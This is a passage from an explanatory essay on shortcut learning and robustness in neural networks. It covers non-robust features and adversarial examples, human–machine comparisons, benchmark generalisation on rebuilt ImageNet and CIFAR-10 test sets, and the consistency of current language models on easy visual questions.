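$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the worst possible change δ from a permitted set Δ, such as all changes too small to see:

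$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose, for example, that pictures have 10,000 pixels, each on average 0.01 units brighter than neutral in cat pictures and 0.01 darker in dog pictures, and that each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A single pixel is little help in telling cats from dogs, but the sum of all the pixels averages +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right answer 84% of the time. An adversary can darken every pixel of a cat picture by 0.02, a fiftieth of the standard deviation. The sum then averages −100, and its sign is right only 16% of the time. In terms of the definitions, the feature's correlation with the label goes from 0.71 to −0.71.

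To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten categories. For each training picture, such as one of a dog, they chose a target category, such as cat. They altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat, then labelled it "cat". To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. A new network trained on them achieved good accuracy on the original test pictures, which were unaltered and correctly labelled.

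In one version they chose the target categories at random, so the visible content of a picture no longer helped to predict its label. In the other they used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat and every cat a bird. The visible content then predicted the training labels, but a network that relied on it would have labelled real dogs as cats in the test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), which repeated the experiment, cites the second version as evidence that networks can learn the faint features even when the visible ones indicate a different category.

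In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. An ordinary network trained on these pictures did well on the normal test and was also much harder to fool. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network did well on the normal test but had almost no resistance to adversarial changes. The weakness therefore comes partly from the data, not just from the training method.

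The faint patterns are real evidence about the category, at least within CIFAR-10. An adversarial change replaces them with evidence for something else, so the change is irrelevant only if we want a classifier to use the same features people use. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. As with the stars and moons, whether a rule counts as a shortcut depends partly on what people want from it.

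The experiment does not show where the patterns come from. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so the patterns could reflect the animals' fur or how people took and processed the photographs. If they come from the processing, they are much like the rulers in the skin images and could disappear in a new collection. Such patterns also do not explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can make some that do not exploit them, and the 2026 paper calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular network.

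### Knowing something and showing it

The claim that a system with the concept would not fail is harder to defend. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, draws on a distinction from linguistics between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect objects to fall, and they drop things because they have poor control of their hands.

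Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each based on an experiment that changed how researchers interpreted a difference between the two.

One approach is to give the machine human limitations. People fail to notice most adversarial changes partly because their eyes can't resolve such fine detail. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks and looked for changes that would still fool the networks. To make them classify a cat as a dog, the researchers had to add features that look doglike to people too, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog".

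Another approach is to give people the machine's limitations. An ImageNet classifier has to choose one of its 1,000 labels, even for a pattern of meaningless bars, which it may label a crossword puzzle. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns and made them choose from a few of the same labels, people agreed with the network more often than chance would predict. A later critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, disputed the choice of statistical tests, although its reviewers noted that agreement was still above chance in the new analyses.

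The third way to compare people and networks fairly is to adapt the task to each. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture until the patch shrinks below a critical size, when their accuracy drops suddenly. Researchers chose patches using people's responses and tested networks on them. The networks' accuracy declined gradually, which the researchers took as a fundamental difference. When another team chose patches using the networks' responses, the networks' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

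Firestone also discusses the cat with an elephant's skin. Networks trained on repainted pictures learned to classify by shape, so Firestone concludes that networks could use shape all along but their earlier training had not required it. This example is less convincing than the others because the retrained network has different weights. Its success shows that the same design can learn to use shape, but reveals little about whether the original network could already do so.

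Fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and networks. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different. None did much better than guessing. In one version, which people can learn from six examples, the best network was not clearly above chance after a million. Blurry human vision can't explain the difference, because people did better, and neither can the answer options, because people and networks had the same two. The networks failed at the task they had trained on, without any shift in the data, so this is better evidence of a missing ability than most cases of brittleness. It applies only to the designs that Kim and colleagues tested.

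### What counts as having a concept

Much of the disagreement depends on what "concept" means. If having a concept means being able to apply it flexibly in new conditions, as Lake and colleagues suggest, then a system that fails after an irrelevant change lacks the concept by definition. The argument is valid, but its conclusion adds little to the observation that the system failed to generalise.

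If a concept is instead something inside the system, such as a representation of birds that is separate from their backgrounds, then failure is only indirect and sometimes misleading evidence that the concept is missing. The Waterbirds network that did badly on mismatched backgrounds could still tell the birds apart on plain grey, and the Breakout agent that failed with an extra rectangle on the screen played well again once another network restored the usual picture. These results show that a system can fail even when it has the relevant ability, but they don't show that either system thought about birds or paddles as a person does.

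Describing which changes a system can cope with may also be more informative than asking whether it has the concept of a ball or a tunnel. The agents in the Toybox experiments, for example, handled balls launched at almost any angle but made no use of a nearly finished tunnel.

People are a less reliable standard than the argument assumes. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", which is judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) includes an everyday reasoning question in which Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and the task is to work out where Chicago is now (to Ali's left). People's accuracy on the study's causal questions was low enough that the researchers recruited another 70 participants to test whether the errors were just random.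 When participants answered questions they had previously got wrong, their answers were moderately consistent with their first ones, so only some of the errors were stable.

If a person answered a question about left and right wrongly, we would probably blame haste, or a rule of thumb that usually works, and few of us would conclude that they lacked the concept. We know from the rest of their life that they can tell the two apart, whereas a benchmark may be the only evidence we have about a classifier.

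People also fail, which is a reason to run the same test on them before drawing conclusions from a machine's failure. On the simplified Atari games, most people's scores rose while those of trained agents fell, often by more than half, so the two were not equally brittle.

### Benchmark gains that carry over

If networks owed most of their success to fragile shortcuts, we might expect progress on a benchmark to vanish as soon as someone collected new data. The best-known test of this is the rebuilt ImageNet test set, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made alongside a new test set for CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell on both, by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues split the increase in error into three parts:

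$$L_{S'} - L_S = \underbrace{(L_{S'} - L_{D'})}_{\text{sampling luck}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_D)}_{\text{different data}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_S)}_{\text{tuning to the old test}}$$

Here S and S′ are the old and new test sets, D and D′ are the distributions they came from, and L is the error rate. Sampling luck is too small to explain the drop, since a test with 10,000 pictures measures accuracy to within about one percentage point. The smaller drops for newer networks count against tuning as the main cause. Straight lines with slopes above 1 describe this pattern closely:

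$$\text{CIFAR-10: new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2$$

An improvement from 90% to 95% on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponds to a rise from about 79% to 88% on the new one. On ImageNet, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and the most accurate network's fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so most of the progress between them was real. Recht and colleagues got almost exactly the original scores when they used only the easiest new pictures, which suggests the new test was slightly harder.

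Both sides of the debate can use this result. The rankings carried over, but the best networks lost accuracy equivalent to about five years of progress on a new test set built by repeating the original procedure. Recht and colleagues conclude that classifiers still don't generalise reliably, even under such mild conditions.

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues found a similar pattern for a wider range of changes. Networks that were more accurate on familiar data were usually also more accurate after a shift, including on satellite images and on pictures from new camera traps. The link was weaker for some artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and for images of tissue from different hospitals. D'Amour's 50 ImageNet networks were another exception, since their accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor guide to their accuracy on pixelated ones.

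### Why rankings can survive when shortcuts do not

Benchmark gains can carry over to new data even if networks use shortcuts, because the cues they rely on still predict the right answer in most new data. Recht and colleagues tried to change as little as possible by collecting new pictures from the same website and a similar period, so a background that often appeared with an animal in the old pictures probably did in the new ones too. By contrast, researchers who raise a paddle or swap a background choose the change most likely to expose a shortcut.

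The following invented example compares two networks. In the original test, the cue contradicts the label in 5% of the pictures.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when cue and label agree | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy when they conflict | 30% | 70% |
| Original test, 5% in conflict | 91.8% | 89.0% |
| Rebuilt test, 8% in conflict | 89.8% | 88.4% |
| Shifted test, 50% in conflict | 62.5% | 80.0% |

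Network A relies more on the cue, but it is still the better network on the rebuilt test and stays ahead until conflicts make up about 11% of the pictures. One can correctly conclude from the first two tests that the ranking carries over, and from the last that network A is brittle.

In the pneumonia X-ray study, a stronger link between hospital and disease raised the network's score at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. A better benchmark score is therefore good evidence of better performance where the useful cues stay roughly the same, but weaker evidence where they differ. It also doesn't show that the system has the ability the benchmark is named after.

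A network can also do better after the test data shifts than its benchmark score predicts. CLIP did so on the rebuilt ImageNet test, apparently because its training data was more varied.

### Consistency in current language models

The systems in this debate were mostly image classifiers, game-playing agents and early language models. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that researchers still disagreed about whether more layers and data would be enough for understanding. Today's leading models do far more than those systems could, including research-level mathematics, but they still make some mistakes that look absurd to people.

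*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured these mistakes with 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%.

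These figures do not estimate how often the models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries in May or June 2026. Google says in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models have improved significantly on the exam over the past six months.

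Inconsistency alone doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly each time, and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. Occasional random slips can therefore make a model's consistency score lower than its accuracy on single answers.

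A shortcut should produce a more regular pattern of errors. Suppose one model always answers three variants of a question correctly and always fails the fourth, which contains a misleading cue. Another model has a 75% chance of answering each variant correctly. Both average 75% when each variant is tried once, and both look unreliable when they have to answer all four correctly. Repeating each variant many times would distinguish them, because the first model's errors would all fall on the same variant. That variant might be harder for some other reason, so researchers would still have to test the model again after changing only the suspected cue.

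Kelly and colleagues ask whether the models lack the ability or fail to use it consistently, which is close to Firestone's distinction between competence and performance. The five best models solved every family when one success in four tries was enough. Unless they were guessing, this suggests that they can do the tasks, but not reliably. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less there than on text and symbols. Some of these failures may therefore begin when the models misread the picture, which more reasoning about the question would not correct.
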